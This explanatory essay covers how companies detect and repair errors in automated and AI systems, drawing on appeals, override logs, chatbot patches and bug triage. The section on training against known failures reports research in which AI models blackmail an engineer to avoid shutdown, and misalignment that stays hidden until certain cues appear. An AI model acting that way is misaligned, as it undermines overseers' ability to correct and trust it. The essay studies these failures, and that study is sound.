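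A reversal may not mean the original decision was an error. An appeal can bring in medical records that the first reviewer never had, and an insurer may reverse a denial because a dispute would cost more than the treatment. To estimate the overall error rate, someone would have to re-examine a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed.

The 0.2% figure may also be too low for these plans. KFF, an American health policy organisation, found in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 50 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2023* (2025) that patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of refusals to approve treatment in advance, and that insurers wholly or partly reversed more than 80% of the refusals that were appealed. At that rate, there would be 12,000 appeals instead of 200, and far more patients would get their treatment. But if one in five of the 88,000 unappealed denials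 was wrong, most of the wrong denials, 17,600 of them, would still stand.

A high reversal rate is still a good reason to investigate. An insurer that loses nine appeals in ten can tell something is wrong with its decisions, its paperwork or the way it handles appeals, even if it doesn't know how many other patients are affected.

### When a chatbot gets company policy wrong

In smaller customer service cases, the remedy may be a coupon. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about fares to attend a grandmother's funeral. The chatbot replied that passengers could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket, but the airline's policy did not allow claims after travel. When Moffatt complained, an employee admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading and noted the issue so that the airline could update the chatbot. Air Canada offered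 Moffatt a $200 coupon.

Moffatt turned down the coupon and went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. The tribunal ruled in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) that the airline had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. It rejected the airline's argument that, in effect, the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, but the ruling was public and newspapers around the world reported it. Other companies therefore learned that they might have to answer for what their chatbots told customers, which they would not have learned from this case if Moffatt had accepted the coupon.

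The benefit to other Air Canada passengers is less clear. The chatbot may have invented the rule or repeated an outdated script, and the tribunal heard little about how it worked. The order covered one customer's loss and did not require the airline to look for anyone else who had relied on the same answer. The only sign of a wider correction in the ruling is the employee's note, which came before any compensation.

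The company behind Cursor, an AI programming tool, made a broader change after a similar mistake. In April 2025 some users found that switching computers logged them out. One wrote to customer support and got a reply signed "Sam", which said that a new policy limited each subscription to one device. Sam was an AI system, and the policy did not exist. The reply spread online and some customers announced that they were cancelling. Michael Truell, one of the company's founders, apologised and said that the company had refunded the user, would label AI-written support emails, and was looking into whether a security change had caused the logouts. The label warns everyone who writes to support that a reply may be unreliable, but it doesn't stop the system from inventing another policy. The company responded after a public row, so it is hard to know whether it would have made any broader change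 if it had quietly refunded the user.

### Settlement, appeals and the people outside the case

Owen Fiss argued in *Against Settlement* (1984) that a lawsuit is more than a private quarrel and that an agreed ending isn't always a good one. The poorer side may need money at once, and may be unable to pay for a trial or judge what its claim is worth, so its consent can reflect weakness more than satisfaction. Fiss also held that courts exist to interpret the law and give it force, which a judge can't do once the parties have withdrawn the case. If a settlement forbids a customer to discuss what happened, the next person with the same complaint can't learn from it, and neither can a journalist or regulator looking for a pattern.

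Settling avoids the risk and delay of a trial. In the Robodebt class action, Murphy thought the negligence claim was weak. If the recipients had taken it to judgment and lost, they would have received no compensation for it and would have had a precedent against them. Many people also have good reason to keep their finances or medical history private. Publishing a decision without the person's name partly protects that privacy. A settlement could do the same by keeping the customer's details confidential while leaving everyone free to describe the fault.

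Evelyn Douek's *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022) makes a different objection, one that applies even when appeals work well. Social media companies decide what to do with millions of posts a day. The usual proposal for holding them to account is to give each user a right of appeal, as a citizen might challenge a decision in court. Douek argues that reviewing posts one at a time can't govern a system of that size. Most of the important choices come earlier, when a company decides what its software should look for and how many harmless posts it is willing to remove by mistake to catch the harmful ones. A successful appeal restores one post but leaves those choices unchanged. Douek proposes that regulators examine those choices, along with figures on the system's overall performance.

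The appeal figures support Douek's point about scale, but an appeal gives a patient whose nursing care ends on Friday a decision from someone who has to look at the facts of the case. Appeals can also produce rulings that affect more than one person, as they eventually did in Australia. Carney left the tribunal in 2017 and published an article on averaging the next year. Another tribunal member relied on the article to rule against the method, and the article and ruling led the Department of Social Services to seek outside legal advice. The advice was unfavourable, and the department left it in draft. By then, newspaper coverage, letters from welfare groups and an ombudsman's investigation had all addressed Robodebt as a whole without ending it. The government gave up averaging only after two individual recipients took it to court.

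## How do manual overrides hide how often a system is wrong?

An employee who overrides a system can correct its mistake before the customer sees it, whereas a refund comes afterwards. The customer then has nothing to complain about. Companies have good reason to employ people to do this, but if they calculate the system's error rate from complaints or finished orders, they will leave out the mistakes those employees corrected.

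If a system errs at a rate *e* and staff catch a share *c* of the errors, errors reach customers at a rate of *e*(1 − *c*). Suppose a system gets 5% of its 10,000 monthly cases wrong and staff catch 90% of those errors. Staff correct 450 errors, and 50 reach customers. If 4% of the affected customers complain, as at the travel company, the 500 errors lead to 2 complaints.

Now suppose a faulty update doubles the error rate. Staff correct 900 errors, another 100 reach customers, and complaints rise to four. A manager would have little reason to notice, because even without the update, about one month in seven would have four or more complaints by chance. But the override log would have 450 more entries than before.

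Very different systems can look the same to customers:

| System's error rate | Share of errors staff catch | Overrides per 10,000 cases | Errors reaching customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | None | 0 | 50 |
| 5% | 90% | 450 | 50 |
| 50% | 99% | 4,950 | 50 |

*Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (Koopman, 2026) argues that driverless taxis should be judged by whether the car and its remote human helper are acceptably safe in combination. That is the right measure for a passenger, but the combination stays safe only while the staff can keep up. If the staff in the example had time for no more than 500 corrections a month, the faulty update would let 500 errors through, ten times as many as before, while overrides rose only from 450 to 500.

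### Three cases of human help behind automation

Presto Automation sold restaurants Presto Voice, a system that took drive-through orders. In January 2023 it told investors that the system had consistently achieved "non-intervention" rates above 95%. According to *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, that rate counted only interventions by restaurant staff. In the first version built on Presto's own technology, which restaurants began using in September 2022, software turned the customer's speech into text, and workers in the Philippines, India and elsewhere entered every order. A later version, tested from June 2023, needed these workers for about 70% of orders.

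Several executives had raised concerns, including one who objected in January 2023 that Presto was advertising 95% accuracy to investors when "AI is doing NONE of the work". The company explained the workers' role in filings between October and December 2023, after it learned of the SEC's investigation. It also disclosed that, at the sites using its own technology, an average of only 85% of orders had gone through without restaurant staff stepping in. Presto settled the case without admitting or denying the findings. The first version needed a person to place every order, even when it had recognized the order correctly, so the 100% figure is not an error rate.

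The facts about Amazon's Just Walk Out are more disputed. The system uses cameras and sensors to work out what shoppers have taken, so they can leave without queuing. The reporter Theo Wayt, quoted by Retail Insight Network, said it needed about 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales in mid-May 2022, against an internal target of 20 to 50. Wayt recalled in The Information's *What's Behind Headlines About Amazon's 'Just Walk Out' Feature* (2024) that Amazon had disputed how many people it employed in India for this work but acknowledged that workers there labelled footage and validated some transactions.

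When the story spread again in April 2024, Amazon (2024) denied that staff watched live video of shoppers to produce receipts. A spokesperson said staff might validate "a small minority" of visits where the software was not confident, according to Outsource Accelerator's *Amazon's checkout system relies on Indian workers for human review*. Wayt's figure and Amazon's account could both be accurate, since the figure was almost two years old by then. A review also doesn't imply an error, because the reviewer may confirm that the receipt was correct. To judge the software, an outsider would need to know how many receipts the reviewers changed.

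Driverless-vehicle companies employ remote assistants, who advise a vehicle when it meets something it can't interpret. In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey asked seven of these companies how often assistants gave advice and how often it changed the vehicle's plan. His office reported in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) that all seven refused to disclose the frequency. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, replied that the frequency "varies". May Mobility argued in its letter that the numbers could mislead because companies measure them differently.

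Waymo, the largest robotaxi operator, called the raw number of requests "not material" in its reply and treated it as a trade secret. It said its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an assistant answers. This is a reasonable objection to counting requests, since a car that asks for advice may be working as intended, but it is a weaker objection to Markey's other question, about how often the advice changed what the car did.

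Staffing figures also don't show how often assistants help the cars. Waymo (2026) reported about 70 assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, which gave more than 400,000 rides a week. That allows at most 106 seconds of an assistant's time per ride. The assistants could be handling ten ten-second exchanges on every ride, or one exchange every hundred rides and waiting the rest of the time.

### What an override log can reveal

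Staff who fix outputs one at a time seldom report the cause, like the nurses who fetched their own linen, but software can record each correction. Hospitals have years of such records because their computer systems interrupt staff with alerts and log whether anyone acts on them. A clinician who dismisses an alert is overriding the system's output.

In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) studied about 1,500 kinds of alert at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, from January to June 2023. Just 11 of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides.

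Overrides had risen sharply for three of the 11 alerts. One of these warned staff that a patient was not under the right isolation precautions for an infection, and its overrides jumped in April 2023, mostly at one site. Technical staff found no error in the alert's logic and no recent change to it. Interviews pointed instead to the hospital's decision, around that time, to stop requiring everyone to wear masks against COVID-19. Bedside nurses at the site, many of them new, also thought that checking isolation was the infection-control team's job. The researchers recommended sending the alert silently to that team. The hospital could see in the log when and where overrides had risen, but it needed the interviews to find out why.

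The other eight alerts made up about 40% of overrides, but their override rates were steady, so a search for sudden rises would have missed them. A flaw present since a system's first day may never cause such a rise. Staff took no action on 99% of some 303,000 reminders to verify a patient's medicines. An expert panel explained that the reminder appeared when doctors opened the task before pharmacists had finished their part.

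Logs can also help a company check whether a repair worked. In 2022, about 90% of remote interactions at Motional, another robotaxi company, concerned unusual stationary obstacles. After the company improved its cars' ability to change lanes and steer around things, the share fell to about 6%, according to its letter to Markey. The improvement is plausible, but the share could also have fallen because other kinds of requests increased, and Motional did not give the totals.

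### Why an override may not mean an error

People override correct output for several reasons. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) warns that frequent false alarms can make dismissal a habit, so that clinicians also miss the alerts that matter. Some users override an alert only to postpone a decision. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025), a study of reminders about high blood pressure in kidney patients, users overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts. For 650 of those, they chose as their reason that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient, none of which means that the alert was wrong.

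People also accept wrong output because they trust it. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. An override log would not record the errors that the readers accepted.

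In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 68 clinicians, mostly nurses, 21 invented cases each. Every case came with an AI recommendation, and the researchers had made 11 of them wrong. The clinicians accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of 680 correct ones (16%).

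Suppose staff behaved the same way with the system that gets 5% of 10,000 cases wrong. They would reject 250 of its 500 wrong outputs, but also about 1,565 of its 9,500 correct ones. Only 14% of the 1,815 overrides would concern real errors. If the error rate then doubled, overrides would rise by just 9%, to about 1,982, so the warning that was obvious in the first example would be easy to miss.

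Staff might well reject fewer correct outputs from a system that was usually right. The clinicians learned after each case whether the AI had been correct, and had good reason to become suspicious. Choudhury and colleagues also counted 50 unrecorded answers as rejections. The calculation still shows why a company can't infer a system's error rate directly from its override rate.

A manual override may itself be wrong. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) had 13 ear specialists and trainees diagnose 100 images alone, then again three months later with an AI system that was right on 95% of them. In 104 readings, clinicians whose first diagnosis differed from the AI's also rejected the AI's diagnosis the second time. Their final answer was correct in only 33 of these readings, and junior residents were correct in 8 of their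 48. A developer who retrained the model on those overrides as if they were corrections would be teaching it mostly wrong answers. Two experts had agreed on the diagnosis for each image, so on harder cases the AI may do worse and the clinicians who override it may do better.

Remote assistants make mistakes too. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from an assistant, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. If a company assumed its assistants' answers were correct, it would log that exchange as a success.

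### What the record must hold

Suppose an employee at the travel company checks some bookings before customers pay and removes insurance that a customer had declined. A useful record would keep the original booking, the correction, the reason for it, and the versions of the software and its instructions. Without the versions, nobody can tell whether a rise in overrides followed an update.

The company also needs to know how many bookings the system handled and how many someone checked. Without those counts, a rise from 450 overrides to 900 could mean twice the error rate or twice the business, and a fall could mean that staff had stopped checking. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) recommends that hospitals also track response times, staff roles and later effects on safety, and not rely on a single override rate. Response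 time helps because someone who dismisses a long warning within a second has probably not read it.

Even a complete record of overrides covers only the outputs that people changed. To find errors in the outputs they left unchanged, the company would have to check a random sample, as with insurance denials that nobody appealed. In the first example, staff left 9,550 outputs unchanged, of which 50 were wrong, so a sample of 1,000 would contain about five errors. The company could also check a sample of the overrides to estimate how many were justified.

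### Workload and surveillance

Software can fill in everything except the reason. If giving a reason takes ten seconds, the 450 overrides in the example would take 75 minutes a month. The Mayo figures imply about 2.3 million overrides in six months, which at ten seconds each would take clinicians more than 6,000 hours. A form that appears only when someone overrides the system also makes accepting a wrong output quicker than overriding it. Asking for reasons in a random sample of cases, and more often when overrides of one kind start to rise, would take less time and probably be more informative.

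Surveillance is harder to deal with because a record of the system's mistakes also records how each employee works. May Mobility records its remote assistants' screens and searches its database of their interactions for sessions they could have handled better. The company says in its letter that it turns these sessions into training exercises, counsels the assistant, and dismisses people whose problems persist or are severe enough. Waymo withdraws an assistant's certification immediately after a mistake and requires retraining. The school bus case shows why a company would want to check its assistants' work. But employees who expect to be judged on their overrides may make fewer, and managers could mistake the drop for an improvement in the software.

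Aurora links each recorded session to an individual, but when an assistant makes an error, the company also considers whether its tools or procedures need to change. It forbids retaliation against employees who report safety concerns. A company could go further by giving the engineers who look for flaws a log without names and having supervisors check performance separately.

Removing every personal detail from the log would make it less useful, because the junior residents' overrides were right much less often than their seniors'. *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement* (2026) proposes breaking override rates down by specialty, ward, seniority and role, where an organisation's rules allow it. But if a ward has only one senior doctor on nights, seniority and shift are enough to identify that doctor.

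## What does a patch to a prompt, filter or single answer leave unfixed?

An override corrects a single output. To keep the failure from recurring, a company may apply a patch, a narrow change such as a filter or an added instruction that leaves the root cause in place. Unlike a refund, a patch can protect people who never complained, but it may protect only those whose requests resemble the reported one.

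Suppose the travel company's assistant tells a customer that the Miramar hotel allows free cancellation, but the hotel charges a fee. The company has no cancellation policy on file for 200 of its hotels, including the Miramar, and for those hotels the model states the most common policy. So far one customer has complained. The company could patch the failure in at least five ways.

| Patch | What it changes | How the failure can return |
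|---|---|---|
| Output filter | Software checks each finished answer and stops any that contains both "Miramar" and "free cancellation" | The model writes "you can cancel at no cost" |
| Blocked name | Software stops every answer that contains "Miramar" | A customer asks about another hotel |
| System-prompt line | The model reads "The Miramar charges for cancellation" before every conversation | A customer asks about another hotel, or uses a product with a different prompt |
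| Edited fact | Engineers alter some of the model's weights so that it associates the Miramar with a fee | A customer asks about another hotel |
| Training on reported cases | Engineers train the model further on correct answers to the questions it got wrong | A customer's question differs too much from the training examples |

Filters and blocked names leave the model unchanged. It still produces the false claim, and other software hides it. A system-prompt line changes the model's input, while editing and further training change its weights. Of the five, only training has much chance of helping customers of the other 199 hotels, and then only if the model learns a general behavior, such as saying that it has no policy on file. To repair the flaw, the company would have to fill in the missing policies or stop the assistant from stating a policy it can't look up.

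Patches can also cause new failures. A block on "Miramar" stops correct answers as well as false ones, including those about a different Miramar in another city. Even one line in a system prompt can have wide effects, as Anthropic found when its word limit for Claude Code lowered scores on an evaluation.

Researchers use model editing to change a single fact in a model's weights. Methods developed from about 2022 could often make a model give the new answer even to a reworded question, but had trouble updating other facts that depend on it. An edited model might say that the Miramar charges a cancellation fee and still recommend it to someone who wants free cancellation. Even a perfect edit would correct only one fact, and the travel company's model would still guess whenever a policy is missing.

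### Blocked names in ChatGPT

In early 2023, members of the public told Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, that ChatGPT was naming him among the people found guilty in a bribery case. According to lawyers quoted by Fortune (2023), Hood had worked for the company involved but had reported the bribes and was never charged. He threatened to sue. OpenAI agreed in April 2023 to filter out the false statements, according to Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024). Ars Technica's reporters noticed in mid-2023 that ChatGPT broke off at Hood's name. A filter outside the model stopped any answer containing the name and showed the user an error message.

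By December 2024, users had found several other names with the same effect, including those of the American law professors Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain. ChatGPT had earlier invented a sexual harassment scandal about Turley and cited a Washington Post article that did not exist. Turley did not sue, and said OpenAI never contacted him. He writes in *Ghosted by ChatGPT* (2024) that for more than a year, people who asked ChatGPT about him got only an error.

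Outsiders can only guess why ChatGPT blocked some names. Zittrain had not asked for his to be blocked, according to The New York Times' *Why Wouldn't ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor's Name?* (2024). Ars Technica found that ChatGPT would still discuss Mark Walters, who had sued OpenAI for defamation.

The filter kept ChatGPT from repeating the accusations against Hood and Turley by name, but it didn't change the model's tendency to make things up when it has little information about someone. The filter also didn't cover OpenAI's API, which other businesses use to build products on its models. The names caused no errors there.

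The filter also affected people who had never complained. Many people share one of the blocked names, David Mayer. A teacher with a David Mayer in the class couldn't have used ChatGPT to sort the register. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer, showed that someone could deliberately stop a session by hiding the name in faint letters in a picture of an equation. Ars Technica suggested that a website could keep ChatGPT from reading its pages in much the same way.

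OpenAI lifted the block and said one of its tools had flagged the name "David Mayer" by mistake. A theatre professor in Manchester with that name had earlier spent years dealing with frozen payments and disrupted travel because a Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had used it as an alias. OpenAI would not say whether the two matters were connected.

Turley's name was still blocked in April 2025, according to MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative advocacy group. It is unclear whether the remaining blocks are still in place. OpenAI told The New York Times that it did not comment on individual cases, so an outsider has to try a name to find out whether it is blocked.

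### The complaints to data protection authorities

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and lets people demand corrections. In April 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained to Austria's regulator that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the complainant.

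OpenAI refused to correct or erase a person's wrong date of birth, according to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024). The company said it could block answers to prompts containing the person's name, but only by blocking all information about them, which was far too broad a fix for one wrong date.

The second complaint concerned a much worse error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. Holmen has never been accused of a crime, but he does have three sons, and his home town is Trondheim, where ChatGPT set the story. According to noyb (2025), which took the case to Norway's regulator in March, OpenAI sent Holmen a template reply when he complained.

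It is unclear how easily the story could recur. The Decoder, a technology news site, could not reproduce it in ChatGPT or four other chatbots. Holmen had asked about his brother earlier in the same chat, and earlier messages may have influenced the answer, but noyb published only a screenshot of the accusation. noyb said the story could be recreated from other accounts but did not publish evidence. Even if nobody can obtain this story again, the tendency behind it may be widespread. A model could invent crimes for thousands of people without inventing the same one twice, so patching individual stories would always leave others unfixed.

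Neither complaint had produced a decision by the autumn of 2026. Austria's regulator tried conciliation, then concluded that it was not solely responsible for the case. A complaints unit at Ireland's regulator has had the case since January 2025, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. noyb's case list, *Artificial Intelligence*, still showed it as pending two years and five months after filing. Ireland's regulator has also taken over Holmen's complaint, according to Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (October 2026).

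noyb seeks different remedies in the two complaints. In Schrems's case, it wants the regulator to investigate how OpenAI keeps personal data accurate and to make the company comply with the law, which could help anyone ChatGPT might describe. In Holmen's case, it asks for an order to delete the output and fine-tune the model so that it produces accurate results about him. If the regulator ordered only that, the next person ChatGPT described inaccurately would have to file another complaint. noyb also suggests a fine, which might push OpenAI towards a broader change.

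The legal question may be harder than it appears in either request. Jansen describes invented answers as an inherent feature of models that produce text by probability, and asks whether every invented statement about an identifiable person is personal data. If some are not, the GDPR's accuracy rule would not apply to them. Meanwhile, OpenAI has added web search to ChatGPT, and noyb accepts in its complaint that this may make the Holmen story less likely to recur. Adding search is a more general change than blocking a name, because it can help with questions about people who have never complained.

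### How OpenAI traced the goblins

OpenAI looked well beyond the first complaints when it investigated a much less serious fault. After it released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users said that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked the model for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins and gremlins in its answers asked colleagues to include those words in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%.

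That did not seem especially alarming. A few months later GPT-5.4 brought a larger rise, and the company investigated again. At the time, ChatGPT let users choose a personality, including one called "Nerdy". The Nerdy setting accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of goblins. Per response, such mentions were about 78 times as common with that setting as without it.

The Nerdy setting's system prompt included an instruction to be playful, which explained part of the difference. A third of the mentions came from users who had not chosen Nerdy, so rewriting that prompt, an obvious patch, would not have affected those mentions.

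OpenAI next looked at reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model's answers receive scores and it becomes more likely to write the kind that scores well. One of the scores rewarded the Nerdy style. OpenAI used Codex, its programming agent, to compare answers to the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets, the Nerdy score tended to be higher for answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins.

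The company had applied this score only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as goblin mentions rose during training with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI thinks a feedback loop can make such a habit spread further. Answers that scored well contained goblins, the company reused some of the model's answers as examples in later training, and the model then mentioned goblins even more. GPT-5.5's training examples contained many goblins and gremlins, and OpenAI also found similar tics involving raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Filtering out the word "goblin" would have missed these other tics, and filtering out every animal would have removed mentions of frogs, most of which were legitimate.

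OpenAI retired the Nerdy setting in March 2026, and creature words became less common in GPT-5.4's answers. It also removed the score that favoured them and filtered them out of its training data. However, GPT-5.5 had begun training before the company found the cause. It never had a Nerdy setting, but it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, so OpenAI added an instruction in Codex telling GPT-5.5 to avoid them.

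Outsiders could see the instruction. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that on 28 April Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, reasoned that the model would probably mention goblins a lot without the instruction. OpenAI published its explanation the next day.

Comparing answers to the same task gives good evidence that the score rewarded mentions of goblins, and the rise without the Nerdy prompt supports the idea that the habit spread. But the company doesn't explain why a score for nerdiness favoured creatures. It also gives percentage rises without the number of goblin mentions per thousand answers, so it's hard to judge how many users would have noticed. Checking whether models trained entirely without the score still overuse the words would be a firmer test of the repair.

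### Does training on known failures fix the rest?

OpenAI changed the training that had produced the goblins. A developer can instead train a model on correct responses to the cases it got wrong, hoping it will learn a general lesson. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. Earlier research had placed AI models in invented dilemmas, and some had behaved very badly, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

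Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests. The researchers trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting a very similar temptation, but the rate fell only to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1%.

Training a model on cases like the test did not reduce its misbehaviour in separate automated audits. The researchers call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall. Similarly, a company that trained its model on last month's complaints and then tested it on the same complaints would see an improvement even if customers with slightly different questions were no better off.

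Examples less similar to the test worked better. In these, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave careful advice. About 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of them improved the test score as much as 85 million tokens of test-like examples, and the model also did better on an older version of Anthropic's audits. Kutasov and colleagues think it helps to teach a model why an action is right as well as which action to take.

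Two of Anthropic's released models fit this pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas resembling its tests, and the model almost never resorted to blackmail in those tests. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not received that training. The models also differed in other ways, so the controlled experiments are better evidence.

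Kutasov and colleagues consider direct training sensible for narrow problems, such as one particular jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules), but they regard blackmail as a symptom of a broader problem. A company with only one complaint often can't tell whether the problem is narrow or broad.

Some remedies leave a fault that appears only under certain conditions. Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as giving bad computer security advice, can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common remedies can hide this effect until a prompt contains certain cues. In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on bad security advice presented as educational. The hidden misbehaviour disappeared if GPT-4.1 had written the training answers itself. But without the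 educational framing, models trained on GPT-4.1's own answers misbehaved at a rate of 76.8% in ordinary tests, compared with 56.3% for models trained on answers from another AI system.

Researchers have also tried to fix the cause inside the model. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) describes work by Dupré la Tour, who found that training on bad advice suppresses internal features linked to helpful behaviour. Reactivating those features can make the model behave well again. This comes closer to repairing a whole class of failures, but it requires finding the right features first.

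### Stopgaps and substitutes

Someone whom a chatbot calls a murderer shouldn't have to wait for researchers to work out why models invent crimes. noyb asked Norway's regulator to restrict the use of Holmen's data during its investigation, and blocking his name might be one way to do that. A block would be crude and would affect anyone who shared the name, but it could keep the accusation from spreading.

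Speed is a good reason to use a patch even when a company knows the root cause. OpenAI had found the source of the goblins when it tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, but the model's training had started too early to benefit. Adding an instruction was much quicker than retraining the model. It was also easy to undo, and OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction for users who like goblins. Changes to weights are harder to reverse selectively, because later training builds on them.

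Some flaws may never justify more than a patch. If a model misspells one hotel's name, a line in the system prompt may be enough. A broad repair can also introduce new faults, and it takes engineers away from more serious problems.

The same patch can be a stopgap or a substitute for a repair, depending on what else the company does. OpenAI's goblin instruction was a stopgap, because the company had also changed the training of later models. The block on Turley's name looks more like a substitute, because it was still there about two years after he wrote about the false accusation, and OpenAI had not publicly explained what else it had done. The company may have made its models more accurate about people in general, but if so, it should have been able to test whether it still needed the block.

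A patch is more likely to take the place of fixing the underlying flaw if it stops the complaints that revealed the error. Suppose the travel company's filter stops 30 false answers about the Miramar in a month, and complaints about the hotel fall to zero. As with overrides, the company needs a log to know that the model is still making the claim. But the filter's log won't include false answers about other hotels. To find those, someone has to ask the assistant about hotels that nobody has complained about.

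The company should also set a condition for removing the patch and assign someone to check whether it has been met. That person can run a copy of the assistant without the filter, ask about cancellation at the Miramar in several ways, and then ask the same questions about a sample of the other 199 hotels. If the answers are right only for the Miramar, the company has corrected one hotel's record but hasn't fixed the flaw.

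## How are bug reports traced to a shared cause, and why is this harder for AI?

The travel company will repair the insurance fee only if somebody works out that 40 tickets describe one fault. Software developers do this routinely, in a process called triage. Someone reads each new bug report and tries to reproduce the failure, which means making it happen again. They rate its severity, check whether anyone has reported it before, and assign it to a developer, who changes the code and closes the report. If the failure comes back, someone reopens the report.

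A bug report normally stays open until a developer fixes the code or decides not to, while a support ticket can close as soon as the customer has a refund. Triage also requires someone to compare each report with earlier ones, which none of the company's 20 support agents had to do. Triage can still underrate a fault's severity. Each customer lost only a small fee, so anyone who rated the fault from a single report would give it low priority, even though the case for fixing it depends on how many people paid.

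Many bug reports are duplicates of earlier reports about the same fault. In *Duplicate Bug Reports Considered Harmful . . . Really?*, Bettenburg, Premraj and colleagues (2008) studied 211,843 reports about Eclipse, a free programming tool. Developers had marked 27,838 of them as duplicates of 16,511 others. The usual practice was to close a duplicate and ignore its contents. One user told the researchers it was frustrating to write a very detailed report and see it closed because someone had already filed a poor one.

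The researchers measured what developers lost by ignoring duplicate reports. Each main report named one operating system, but together with its duplicates it named an average of 1.63. If a crash happens on both Windows and Linux, a developer has less reason to look for a cause specific to Windows. Duplicates also added an average of 0.92 stack traces, which list the parts of the program that were running when it crashed, and 0.28 of these pointed to code that the main report had not mentioned. When the researchers trained software to suggest who should fix a bug, the right developer was among its top five suggestions 51% of the time without the duplicates and 56% with them. This gain is modest and comes from a single project, and the researchers accept that extra information can also distract a developer.

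The number of duplicate reports can be a poor guide to the number of people affected. One Eclipse user, probably a tester with an automatic tool, filed 40 reports of the same fault within a minute. Another 521 duplicates probably came from people who pressed the submit button more than once. Some people filed a second report on purpose because nobody had acted on the first. Over almost 900 days, 33 different users reported that one component was running out of memory, which is much better evidence of a widespread fault.

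Checking a duplicate can also take more than 20 minutes, according to *The bug report duplication problem*, which may be why few people keep track of them. *Extracting information from duplicate fault reports* (2025), a blog post by someone who asks researchers for data on duplicates, says they rarely have it because they didn't bother to record it.

### How Microsoft sorted crashes from a billion computers

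By the late 1990s, Microsoft had tens of millions of users, too many for programmers to read every crash report. In 1999 it introduced Windows Error Reporting, which sorts the reports automatically. *Debugging in the (Very) Large* (Glerum, Kinshumann and colleagues, 2009) describes the system's first ten years. By the end of that period, it ran on about a billion computers.

When a program crashes, Windows asks the user for permission to send a report. Software on the computer then builds a label from the program's name and version, the component that failed and the position of the instruction that was running. Reports with the same label go into the same "bucket", which ideally contains all reports of one bug and no others. Microsoft's servers then refine the buckets using about 500 further rules.

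In more than 90% of cases, the computer sends only the label, and the server adds one to a count. If programmers need more, the server requests a copy of part of the memory from the next few computers with the same crash. By default it tries to collect three copies per bucket every 30 days, though one team gathered 100,000 to investigate a single set of failures.

The counts let programmers start with the bugs that affect the most people instead of those that "the loudest customers" report. In a test version of Word 2010, less than 0.1% of the buckets contained a quarter of the reports.

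Collecting reports in one place can also reveal a cause that isn't visible in any single report. Microsoft once received a large number of crash reports that seemed to point to a part of Windows that records system events. Of the affected computers, 96% were running the same device driver from another company, a far higher share than among computers in general. Microsoft contacted the company, which found the bug in its code. In another case, a processor manufacturer had already published a description of a fault but didn't know how often it occurred until Microsoft presented the figures. The manufacturer then released a fix, and crashes fell to 20% of their peak within two days.

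Windows Error Reporting also helps the person whose computer crashed. If Microsoft already has a fix, the user immediately receives a link to it, as happened with 47% of crashes in the kernel, the core of the operating system. The crash still counts towards the total. A travel company could likewise help each customer and track the underlying problem by having its refund tool record which charge each refund was for.

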